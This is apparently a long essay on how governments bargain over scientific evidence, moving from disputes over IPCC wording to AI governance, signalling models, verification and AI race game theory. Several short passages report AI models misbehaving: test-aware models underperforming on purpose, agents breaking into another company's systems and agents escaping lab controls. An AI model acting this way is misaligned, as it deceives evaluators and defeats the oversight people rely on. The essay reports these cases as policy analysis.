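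Hai describes the fight between polluters as distributional. Each side prefers different sentences, all of which can be true. Emerging economies favour those about who has emitted the most since industrialisation began, which point to Europe and the United States, while rich countries favour those about whose emissions are growing now, which point to China and India.

The 13% calls for some caution because Hai's model measures only the positions that countries express. Small countries cluster in the middle of the scale, and Hai thinks this is more likely because their delegations lack the capacity to intervene than because their views are moderate. A vulnerable state with two delegates may disagree strongly with a large polluter without the record showing it.

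Next he asked whether certainty changes these fights. The IPCC attaches a level of confidence or likelihood to nearly every statement, and Hai turned these labels into a scale from 1, for the most certain, to 4, for the least. His regression estimates how a pair's agreement score changes for each standard deviation of distance between the two countries in UN voting:

change in agreement = −0.271 + 0.029 × uncertainty

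This comes to about −0.24 on the most certain statements and about −0.16 on the least certain, so political rivals still clash over uncertain science, but by roughly a third less. Hai describes the second coefficient as negative in his text, but in his table it is positive, at 0.029, or 0.030 once he controls for factors such as trade, distance and alliances. The table must be right, because a negative coefficient would mean that rivals clash more over uncertain statements, which is the opposite of what he concludes and what his graph shows.

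His explanation is that uncertainty gives rival polluters something to agree on. China and the United States disagree about who should pay for cutting emissions, but both benefit from a summary that makes the case for cuts look weaker. They can both ask the authors to stress the doubt about an uncertain finding, but when a finding is nearly certain, they are left to argue about who is blamed in the sentence.

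The effect is small. For the pairs of countries furthest apart in UN voting, the predicted score is 0.37 higher on a highly uncertain statement than on a highly certain one, and Hai warns that this estimate is noisy. For the United States and Saudi Arabia, it would amount to about two fewer disagreements in 574 statements. Hai argues that the effect is still important because it is roughly the predicted gap between how the United States gets on with Saudi Arabia and with Japan. But he calls the result "only suggestive", and uncertainty improved the fit of his model only modestly. He had expected uncertainty to increase conflict between large and small emitters too, but found no detectable effect.

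Another reason for caution is that certain and uncertain statements tend to be about different subjects. Scientists know fairly precisely how much each region has emitted, which can be used to assign blame, but they know less about future damage, which is less useful for that purpose. Rivals might therefore clash over the more certain statements because of their subject rather than their certainty. Hai partly addresses this by comparing statements within the same section of a report and testing several other explanations. It would be more convincing to follow one finding through successive reports as scientists became surer of it.

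If he is right, each side of the older argument was partly right. In 1990 the IPCC was uncertain whether human activity was warming the atmosphere, and by 2021 it called this "unequivocal" in a summary that governments had to approve. Certainty removed most of the room for that dispute, but it probably sharpened the dispute over who should pay. Agreement on vague science is not necessarily good either. Hai suggests that uncertainty may have helped to bring so many countries into the Paris Agreement of 2015, which has voluntary targets and no formal penalties.

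### What this would predict for AI

The science of AI risk is less certain than most science that governments receive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that there is no consensus on the best methods for modelling these risks. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident because they can list most of the ways a reactor fails and put a probability on each step. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose AI system, because people use it for almost anything. Most research on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios, and few methods exist for estimating how likely they are.

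Hai's finding would then predict that the United States and China can, for now, agree fairly easily on weak readings of the evidence, because both lead in AI and would have something to lose from a strong case for restraint. As the evidence improves, they should clash more over which of them has to hold back.

The distribution of AI would give the United States and China much to disagree about. Companies in the two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to a UN News (2026) summary of findings by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States has 75% of total computing power and China has 15%, but the US lead is smaller in notable AI models released in 2025. The panel counts 59 from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world.

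Any agreement to limit AI would need a way to measure what it limits, and the choice between these two measures would matter because a rule on each new advanced model would fall on the two countries much more evenly than a cap on computing power. Both measures have a scientific basis, since computing power is a cause of what AI systems can do and the models themselves are what people use or misuse. Each government's experts could easily argue that the other side's measure is naive. This dispute would closely resemble the one over past and present emissions, and better measurement would not end it.

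The prediction has not held up especially well so far. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two governments were moving apart in mid-2026, while the science was still very uncertain. But the evidence may also have grown stronger that summer, or the divide may have been over who should govern AI and had little to do with how to interpret research. Hai measured arguments over the wording of findings. Governments don't negotiate the wording of the UN panel's reports, so there is no record of such arguments with which to repeat his study.

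AI also differs from climate change in what governments want. They want computing power itself, whereas greenhouse gases are an unwanted by-product. A country that cuts its emissions loses money, but one that limits its AI may also lose military and economic power to a rival, which is harder to compensate. Among weaker states, those threatened by rising seas ask large polluters to stop, but on AI the G77 mostly asks for a share of the technology. Vulnerable countries may therefore never form a coalition on AI that presses for the strongest reading of the science.

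Hai's best predictor may also have stopped working, because it depends on the United States voting with its traditional partners, as it mostly did between 2007 and 2013. In February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the AI panel, Paraguay was the only country that voted with the United States. Finally, Hai assumes that uncertainty about the climate is the same for everybody and that no state is hiding the answer. With AI, a government or a company may know things about its own systems that others can't check.

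### How politicians read evidence

Hai treats each state as a single actor that reads the science correctly and then bargains over it. Experiments on politicians suggest that some of the problem arises before the bargaining, when officials misread the numbers.

In survey experiments reported in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) showed 954 Danish politicians figures on two suppliers of a public service and asked which performed better. The figures allowed only one correct answer. Danish politicians tend to have firm views on whether public or private suppliers do such work better, and they were more likely to answer wrongly when the correct answer went against those views. According to Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, the pattern was the same for schools, rehabilitation after surgery and road maintenance, and voters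 who took the same test had similar results.

In another experiment, the researchers varied how much evidence the politicians saw while keeping the relative performance of the two suppliers constant. They expected more evidence to weaken the influence of prior attitudes, based on a theory that people can explain away unwelcome information only up to a point. Instead, the politicians relied more on their prior attitudes when they had more evidence. This looks like a small version of what Sarewitz described, since a longer list of figures gives people more chances to find one that suits them.

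The bias may be hard to correct. *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information*, a follow-up by Christensen and Moynihan, found that politicians resist attempts to correct such biases more than the general public does. This is discouraging because the evidence is supposed to improve politicians' decisions.

These experiments probably overstate how badly governments read evidence. The politicians answered a survey alone and nothing depended on their answers, whereas a minister has officials who will usually notice if she has misread a table. On the other hand, the question about the table had a right answer, and a report on whether people could lose control of AI systems is much easier to interpret as support for what the reader already believes.

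*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment with officials from 2,150 municipalities in Brazil. In one part, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they valued studies with larger samples more highly. They changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In the other part, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about research on a simple policy, sending taxpayers a letter reminding them to pay. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. Because the mayors were chosen at random, the difference is good evidence that the research itself changed policy.

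The Danish and Brazilian results are compatible. A reminder letter is cheap, it brings in money that every mayor wants, and no party's identity depends on opposing it. The Danish politicians had to interpret figures that bore on one of the oldest arguments between left and right. Research seems to change policy most easily when officials can use it to get something they already want. If so, a cheap way to protect power grids from AI-assisted hackers could spread quickly, even among rival states. Evidence that a government should give up a lead in AI would be closer to the Danish case, and probably harder to accept. Neither experiment tested this, since a Brazilian mayor who sends reminder letters doesn't have to worry about what the next town will do.

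A government can also withhold evidence from others. *Global Governance Under Populism* (Carnegie, Clark and Zucker, 2024) argues that populist governments undermine international organisations in this way. These organisations depend heavily on what their members choose to report, so a government can weaken an assessment without disputing its contents.

A government that suppresses information about AI creates the weak evidence it can later cite as grounds for doubt. Weak evidence and political interest can therefore both explain the same disagreement between governments. If the UN panel's next report contains little about some danger, the reason may be that scientists failed to find an answer or that someone declined to give them the data.

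### The United States leaves the IPCC

American conduct towards the IPCC shows that a government can decide to leave a scientific body even when the evidence is nearly certain. The United States took part in the 2021 session that approved the word "unequivocal". In February 2025 the new Trump administration kept American officials from attending an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention, the treaty under which states negotiate over emissions. American scientists can still write for the IPCC, because observer organisations may also nominate authors, but their government has given up its role in approving the text.

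The clearest change before the withdrawal was in the party in power. No scientific finding explains the withdrawal, since confidence that people are warming the planet had, if anything, grown since 2021. Strategic interest doesn't explain it very well either, because the United States was also a large emitter and a rival of China under President Biden. But party alone is not a full explanation, since Trump left the Paris Agreement in his first term and stayed in the IPCC. The science had not weakened between his two terms, so the change must have come from his administration's priorities or from what it thought it could do without serious consequences.

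The United States' decision to leave the IPCC is also odd if one thinks of the panel as a place where states bargain, because a government that wants weaker wording has good reason to stay and argue for it. Leaving has made it easier for China, India and other large emitters to get the wording they prefer. The decision makes sense mainly for a government that no longer expects to negotiate over climate change, or that cares more about how leaving looks to people at home than about what the IPCC's reports say.

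The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI hopes that its scientific character will make its findings "resilient to political cycles". The IPCC's findings are as well supported as they were before the American election, but they did not keep the American government involved, even though they were nearly certain and the government had earlier approved them. A report on AI that is much less certain, and that no government has approved, is unlikely to do better with an administration that does not want it.

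Still, the United States is one of the IPCC's 195 members, and most governments have reacted differently. Saudi Arabia, whose income depends on oil, has stayed in, and its delegates can keep trying to remove sentences from the panel's reports.

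## Why governments doubt each other's evidence

When governments argue over climate change, anybody can read the research. But companies and ministries hold much of the evidence about AI, and foreign governments can't inspect it. Political scientists call such evidence private information. A government that hears a rival's warning about AI therefore has to judge both the science and the rival's motive for sharing it.

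### The incentive to misrepresent

The standard account of this problem comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why states fight when war harms both sides and there should be some bargain that both would prefer. One answer is that they disagree about who would win. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, the winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side $20. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from war and will accept no less in a bargain, but $100 isn't enough to give both sides $80.

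Fearon granted that emotion can distort leaders' estimates and that analysts may reach different conclusions because the world is complicated. But he argued that fully rational states could disagree like this only if each knew something the other didn't. They could tell each other what they know and avoid the war, but in his account they don't because each also wants good terms. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that an enemy can't prepare.

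Similar incentives apply to evidence about AI. A government that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to overstate the danger of advanced AI. A government that wants to keep building has a reason to understate it. It may also keep quiet about a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to break into power grids, because it hopes to use that capability as a weapon.

Fearon showed that a state may learn nothing from a rival's announcement if the rival loses nothing by making it. Suppose state A is deciding how much territory to seize and would seize less if state B declared itself ready to fight. B would then say so whether or not it was ready, and A, knowing this, would ignore the declaration. Likewise, if a government would warn its rival to stop building AI no matter how safe AI was, the rival learns nothing from the warning, even when it is true.

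### How much of a warning gets through

Rivals usually have some interests in common. Neither the United States nor China, for example, wants terrorists to have a new pathogen. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much one side will reveal to another when their interests only partly overlap. In their model, an informed sender gives a receiver a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message itself doesn't affect either side's payoff, and the receiver can't check it. The sender never reveals exactly what it knows, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer the two sides' preferences are.

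Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, and Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, both work through a simple version of the model, which also fits a warning about AI. Suppose the risk from a new kind of AI system, r, could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only government A knows what it is. Government B then chooses a level of restraint, a. B wants its restraint to match the risk, while A wants B's restraint to be higher than that by an amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between what it wanted and what B does:

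B's loss = (r − a)²

A's loss = (r + b − a)²

Suppose government A knows how large a risk is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants government B to respond as if it were 0.1 larger. If B believed exact figures, A would add 0.1 to every one of them, so B can't take them at face value. A rougher message might work better, but A can still have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose A says only "low" or "high", and the line between them is at 0.5. B would respond to "low" with 0.25 and to "high" with 0.75, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the risk is 0.45, A wants a response of 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so A will say "high" even though the risk is below the line.

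B can trust the message only if the line is in a place where A has no reason to cheat. When the risk is exactly on the line, A's preferred response has to be halfway between B's two responses. If the line is at c, this means

c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = ½ − 2b.

Governments may doubt each other's evidence when they want different responses to the same risk. Suppose government A knows how large a risk is on a scale from 0 to 1, while government B knows only that every value is equally likely. B wants its response to equal the risk, but A wants B's response to be 0.1 higher. Because A has a reason to exaggerate, B can't trust a precise figure from A, and A can credibly report only whether the risk is above or below 0.3. B responds with 0.15 to a low report and 0.65 to a high one, which are the midpoints of the two ranges. The dividing line is at 0.3 because A would then want a response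 of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so A gains nothing by misreporting which side the risk is on.

If b is 0.05, A can credibly send one of three messages. By the same reasoning, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.2, so the boundaries between them are near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth range wouldn't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to more than 1. At b = 0.25, the boundary between "low" and "high" falls to zero, so A would say "high" whatever it knew.

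| Extra restraint A wants (b) | Ranges B can tell apart | B's responses | B's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |

A small difference in aims therefore removes a lot of information from A's warnings. At b = 0.1, A wants B to be only slightly more careful than B would choose to be, yet A's warning of "high" risk covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so B can't tell a moderate danger from an extreme one.

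The alarming message is also vaguer than the reassuring one, because B expects A to exaggerate. If A wanted less restraint instead, its alarms would be more precise than its reassurances. A warning about AI from a government that plainly wants to go ahead should therefore count for more than the same warning from one that wants its rival to stop.

A also suffers from B's distrust. At b = 0.1, A's average loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if A could bind itself to tell the truth. So even a government tempted to exaggerate has a reason to want ways to make its evidence believable.

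Nobody has measured b, the gap between what the two governments want, for the United States and China, and it probably varies with the harm. It should be small for terrorists and pathogens, where their aims are much the same, and large for limits on computing power, which would set one of them back more than the other. If so, they should be able to communicate evidence about pathogens fairly well, but evidence that bears on who leads the AI race hardly at all.

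### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that A knows the risk exactly, but no government knows the risk from AI that well. The government receiving a warning also usually has its own scientists, and two AI powers each send and receive warnings.

Blume and colleagues describe several extensions of the model, most of which let more information through. For instance, lying may carry a penalty, or the two sides may talk more than once or use a mediator. More surprisingly, their own result shows that occasionally garbling messages can help, because the receiver then reacts less strongly to them. With b = 0.1 and one message in 126 garbled, three ranges are possible instead of two. But B's average loss falls only from about 0.031 to 0.030, so the garbling would hardly be worth arranging.

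More importantly, the Crawford–Sobel model leaves out proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with an older approach in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Under those rules, a government whose tests showed very little danger would publish them, and the government with the next best results would publish too, so as not to look worse than it was. In the end, everyone would take silence as a sign of the worst possible results. But this works only if a government with good results has no other reason to stay silent, and with AI it often has one.

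### Who holds the evidence and why they keep it

Developers hold most of the evidence about AI risk. They choose which test results governments see and, as Kumari reports in *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*, design most of the safety tests themselves. *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, CADE's summary of that report, adds that tests before release don't always predict how a system will behave in use. A government that passes on a company's results in good faith may therefore still mislead its rival, because the company had its own reasons for choosing what to test and share.

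Intelligence services hold much of the remaining evidence. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, government teams have documented hostile states using advanced models to automate cyberattacks. Because intelligence work is secret, it is hard to establish how much else the services know.

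In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explain why a state may withhold evidence that would help its own case. They wrote about nuclear weapons, trade and war crimes, but the problem is similar for AI. A state that reveals what it knows about a rule-breaker can get others to act, but it also shows how it found out, and rule-breakers can then adapt. In 1962 the United States published its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won it a great deal of support. A CIA memo the next year complained that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading them about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but they kept this quiet even though they recognised that publicity would help to stop the programme.

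Company secrets create the same dilemma. When the European Union accused South Korea of unfairly supporting its shipbuilders, South Korea refused to disclose details of the shipbuilders' costs, saying that competitors would benefit. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it was protecting its firms or hiding a violation. Competitors could also learn how an AI model works and what it can do from the full record of a safety test, so a government that refused to release one would leave its rivals with the same doubt.

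Carnegie and Carson think that publishing a conclusion without the sensitive details usually fails, because others need those details to check the claim. Without them, a government with a stake in the outcome is just making an assertion, which is the situation Crawford and Sobel modelled. A government can show the details to its closest allies, but they are rarely the ones it needs to persuade.

A government may also worry about what will happen if others believe its evidence. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken international rules, because it shows how common cheating is and makes the cheating look more threatening. For example, if the US government announced that a Chinese laboratory was secretly close to a dangerous breakthrough, American companies might demand permission to go faster.

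### A vault for secrets

Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that receives sensitive evidence from states in confidence, checks it, and publishes only the conclusion. The body needs good security and a reputation for being unbiased. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, got better at protecting secrets, states shared more intelligence with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) concludes that such sharing is risky for both the spies and the inspectors but critical to verifying arms control.

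The IAEA's experience is the best evidence that rival states' secrets can be used for a common purpose, but the agency had advantages that an AI body would lack. It had rules to enforce and knew what a violation looked like. Carnegie and Carson also think that small bodies with narrow tasks keep secrets better than the sprawling UN bureaucracy. An intelligence service would probably hesitate to give anything valuable to the UN Scientific Panel on AI, because some of its members come from rival countries.

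A body that relied on secret evidence about AI would also give influence to the states with the most to share. Because states would still choose what to disclose, the body would probably learn a lot from the United States about Chinese systems and much less about American ones. China would have good reason to distrust its conclusions, even if every document the body received was genuine.

### Signals that cost something

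According to Fearon, a signal is informative only if a less determined state might be unwilling to send it. His examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and making threats that would hurt a leader politically if they proved empty. These mostly show that a state is willing to fight. The closest equivalent in AI is probably building huge data centres, which shows that a state means to compete. A government with an honest warning about AI needs to signal the opposite, that it is willing to hold back.

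A government could show that it is worried about AI by holding back its own developers, which a government that cared only about winning would be reluctant to do. This would be convincing, but a leading state would give up part of its lead, perhaps to a rival that used the time to catch up. Smaller gestures reveal less about a government's motives. GCSP notes that in June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the American government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing. A government could want this access because it was worried about AI, or because it wanted an early look at new hacking tools.

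Even when a government makes a large sacrifice to show that it takes a risk seriously, other governments learn only what it believes. If the United States halted its largest AI training runs, China would learn that American officials were afraid, but it would still have to find out whether their fear was justified.

### Independent and joint tests

Outside testing is the most direct way to check a company's claims about its AI. The UN panel called for standardised tests by third parties and, according to Kumari, compared AI with aviation and medicines, where outside checks are compulsory. Using an outside tester removes the suspicion that the company assessed itself, although a foreign government may still ask who chose the tester.

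The bigger problem is that the tests aren't very good yet. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and described testing as an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might do harm. They quote Britain's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests, as saying that the tests can't certify that a system is safe.

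The review also discusses the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer difficult biology questions probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon. But a model that answers them well may still be no use to an amateur in a laboratory. He therefore suggests starting from the evidence that would convince a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon with AI's help. A hostile government would find that much harder to dismiss than a test score. Poor scores have since become less reassuring, however, because a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability.

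In a joint test, two governments would examine the same model together, so neither would have to trust the other's report. This would address Fearon's problem well, but it would raise the one that Carnegie and Carson describe. Neither China nor the United States is likely to give the other's inspectors access to its model weights. A joint test of whether a model can attack a power grid would also teach both governments something about how to attack one. GCSP expects governments to keep some tests classified while scientists standardise others for open use.

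Rival states could agree on a test and each run it at home. This looks feasible, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with the organisation Concordia, already requires tests for extreme risks before release. The results would be comparable, but either side could still hide a bad one. Tests would be more convincing if both governments ran them on models that anybody can download, because each could repeat the other's work without revealing any secrets. Such tests could settle some disputes about what AI can do, but not disputes about secret or unreleased systems, which rivals have most reason to fear.

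### Reports of incidents

A report of an incident is often more believable than a forecast, especially if it embarrasses the government that makes it. A GCSP article lists several rules that require incident reports. California's law covers the theft of model weights and loss-of-control events, New York's sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks also require rapid reporting of serious incidents. The article proposes a common definition and a 72-hour deadline everywhere, and cites the similarity of the existing rules as a sign that the major powers are converging.

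These are mainly duties that developers owe to authorities at home, though. A rule requiring a Chinese company to inform Beijing doesn't give Washington any information. The two governments could share this information through their planned incident channel, but only if each chooses to use it.

Evidence of an AI incident is easier to trust when someone other than the developer witnessed it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a separate company with its own records, so the world didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account. If an agent escapes its controls but someone stops it inside the laboratory, the developer may be the only one who knows. Reporting such a case could also reveal a weakness that a rival might exploit before anyone has fixed it. Other governments therefore can't tell whether an absence of reports means that nothing happened or that nobody admitted it.

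### Checking that a rival keeps a promise

Verification means checking whether states keep an agreement. Most of the proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would apply to AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Computing power is easier to monitor than most other features of AI because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can measure it.

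The first difficulty is where to set the threshold. Proposals for international agreements set the lowest threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, while the European Union's AI law uses 10²⁵. South Korea and China have both used roughly 10²⁶, according to GCSP, as did an American executive order under Biden. It is encouraging that several governments chose similar figures, but 10²⁶ is 100,000 times the strictest proposal, so a lot of development that some researchers consider risky would fall below it.

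Any fixed computing threshold also goes out of date. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need only 10²⁴ in 2030. Some proposals therefore call for reviewing the threshold every year, or even every few months. Each review would require new evidence about what systems of a given size can do, and governments would again have to decide whose evidence to trust.

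Inspections also cause trouble, as they did in the talks on banning nuclear tests. Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for, and finding out may require access that exposes company or military secrets. Ho and colleagues thought it would be "highly difficult" to monitor AI adequately across major geopolitical divides, although they added that the great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. Verification could still be very useful, since a government may accept a limit it can check even if it distrusts the other side's reasons for proposing it. But the ability to enforce a limit doesn't settle a disagreement between governments about whether AI is dangerous enough to need one.

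### What an outsider can check

| Fact | Can a foreign government check it now? |
|---|---|
| The location and rough size of the largest data centres | Mostly, because they need land, buildings and a great deal of electricity |
| What a publicly available model can do | Partly, by testing it, though a poor result may be the fault of the test |
| What the chips in a data centre are doing | Not reliably, unless the owner allows access |
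| What an unreleased model can do | Not without help from the developer or from spies |
| Whether an accident has happened inside a laboratory | Usually only if someone there reports it |
| Whether an advanced AI agent will stay under human control | No, and its developer can't be sure either |

Governments can check how much a rival is building much more easily than they can check how dangerous the result is. Because satellites can show a new data centre but not the precautions inside it, governments may be more inclined to assume the worst.

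Control of advanced agents differs from the other problems in the table because secrecy is only a small part of it. If every laboratory were opened, each government would see what the other's tests had found and how carefully its developers worked, but neither would find a guarantee of control, since none exists. The two governments could still disagree, because analysts with the same information can reach different conclusions about something this complicated. Fearon set this possibility aside in his theory of rational states.

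## Why governments that believe in the same danger may still race

Even if Washington and Beijing accepted the same estimate of how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe, they might still race to build it. Each would also have to judge what it could gain by racing and what the other would do, and science can't answer either question. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show how much difference a shared estimate would make.

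### A race between two states

In a simple model with invented numbers, two states each choose between racing to build a powerful AI system and holding back. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, the competition uses up most of the gains and each gets 1. If either state races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, in which both states lose 10 and get none of the benefits.

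A state that expects its rival to hold back can get 3 by doing the same. If it races instead, it can expect

5 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 5 − 15p

The two choices are equally good when p is 2/15, or 13.3%. If T is the gain from racing alone, R the benefit of joint restraint and L the loss in a catastrophe, the threshold is

p* = (T − R) / (T + L)

Below 13.3%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. Above 13.3%, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back if the other does.

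Racing is still a state's best response to a rival that is racing. The state's expected payoff is 1 − 11p if it joins in and −10p if it stays out, and the first is larger unless catastrophe is certain (p = 1). The rival has already created the danger, so staying out only gives up a possible gain.

| Probability of catastrophe | 5% | 15% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
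| Race alone | 4.25 | 2.75 | 2 | −1 |
| Hold back while the other races | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −4 |
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.65 | −1.2 | −3.4 |
| How sure a state must be of its rival's restraint before it holds back | Never sure enough | 77% | 44% | 13% |

### What better evidence would change

Two governments that put the risk at 15% and 40% are both above the threshold, and both would keep to joint restraint if they trusted each other. Scientists could spend years narrowing the gap between those estimates without changing the kind of game the two governments are in. Their work could still help, because a government that puts the risk at 15% needs to be 77% sure that its rival will show restraint, while one that puts it at 40% needs to be only 13% sure.

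Estimates of 5% and 20% are closer together but lead to a race. The government with the 5% estimate will race whatever its rival does. The other would prefer joint restraint, but if it knows what its rival believes, it will race too. By its own estimate, its payoff is then −1.2, compared with 3 under joint restraint. The less worried government therefore decides the outcome, and making the other more worried would not change it.

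How much evidence is enough depends on the governments' interests. If the gain from racing alone rises from 5 to 8, the threshold rises from 13.3% to 27.8%, and two governments that both put the risk at 20% are back in a prisoner's dilemma, although the science hasn't changed. Alarming evidence could even start a race. If a report convinces both governments that AI is more powerful than they thought, it might raise their estimate of the risk from 15% to 25% and the gain from racing alone from 5 to 8. They would then move from an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma, even though they see more danger than before.

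The threshold also depends on how bad a government thinks the catastrophe would be. If the loss is 100 rather than 10, the threshold falls to 1.9%. The size of the loss depends partly on facts and partly on the value judgement about acceptable risk described earlier.

### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

The game assumes that the two states have identical interests and choose once, at the same time. Its most important assumption is that the risk is the same whether one state races or both do. This is reasonable if the danger comes only from whichever system is finished first, but less reasonable if each project is a separate source of danger.

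Suppose instead that each racing state independently causes a catastrophe with probability p. If both race, the risk is 2p − p², or 36% when p is 20%. If p is above 9.1%, a state should stay out of a race that its rival has started. Between 9.1% and 13.3%, each state prefers to race only if the other holds back, a situation that game theorists call chicken. Above 13.3%, each state should hold back whatever the other does, so trust no longer matters. How the risks of separate projects combine may therefore be as important a scientific question as the size of each risk.

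Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, made the same simplifying assumption and listed it among their limitations. They studied a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries choose between a careful pace and a hasty one. The first to succeed gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either was hasty. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a hasty one. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

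(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and otherwise a game in which both careful development and joint haste are stable. The left side shows that a great prize is not enough to cause a race. If haste raises a country's chance of winning only from 50% to 60%, it is worth only a tenth of the difference between coming first and second.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. In the model, a state that pauses to make its system safe may still win, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. One state's restraint therefore makes everybody safer, even if its rival races.

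For two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race, the formulas give two thresholds. A state should pause along with its rival if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. It should pause even while its rival races if losing control would be about 8.9 times as bad. These figures assume the states are fairly certain what it takes to build a superintelligence. If they are less certain, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. When one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

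The paper argues that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and that this brings a stable pause closer. Its examples include the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes founded around that time. But a government can open a safety institute without believing that the harm from losing control would outweigh the benefit of winning the race. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

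### Fear and unreliable promises

A state may race out of fear rather than a wish to dominate. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels threatened and arms in turn, and both may end up less safe. Abraham and colleagues note that this happens especially when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. This is often a problem with AI, since a model that finds software flaws can help a country repair its own power grid or break into another country's.

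The security dilemma can turn an assurance game into a race even though neither state wants to race alone. At a risk of 15%, a state in the game above needs to be 77% sure that its rival will hold back, so a one-in-four chance that the rival will race is enough to make it race too. Shared evidence of danger gives each government a reason to hold back, but neither can tell from it what the other will do. Inspections could help, but they bring the problems of secrecy and access described earlier.

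In a prisoner's dilemma, two states can understand each other's intentions and still fail to cooperate. At a risk of 5%, each state gains 1.25 by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. Both know this, so neither can believe the other's promise, even though both would be better off if they kept their promises. This is a commitment problem, another of Fearon's explanations for war. He was especially concerned with shifts in power, because a state that is about to become stronger can't bind itself not to exploit its strength later. A country leading in AI might sincerely promise to share the benefits of a breakthrough, but once it had the breakthrough, perhaps nobody could make it keep that promise.

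Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can enforce promises by threatening to stop cooperating. Abraham and colleagues examined whether this would work for AGI, whose arrival would end those repeated dealings. In one version of their model, countries cooperate if the yearly returns from careful development outweigh the temptation to win the race. The temptation counts for more the sooner AGI might arrive. If the chance of its arrival in a given year rises from 10% to 50%, the temptation weighs nine times as heavily against those returns. Evidence that AI is progressing quickly could therefore make cooperation harder while making the danger more obvious.

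Some deals could give both sides a continuing reason to comply. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each complies because it would lose something by leaving. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between the two states.

### Choosing between deals

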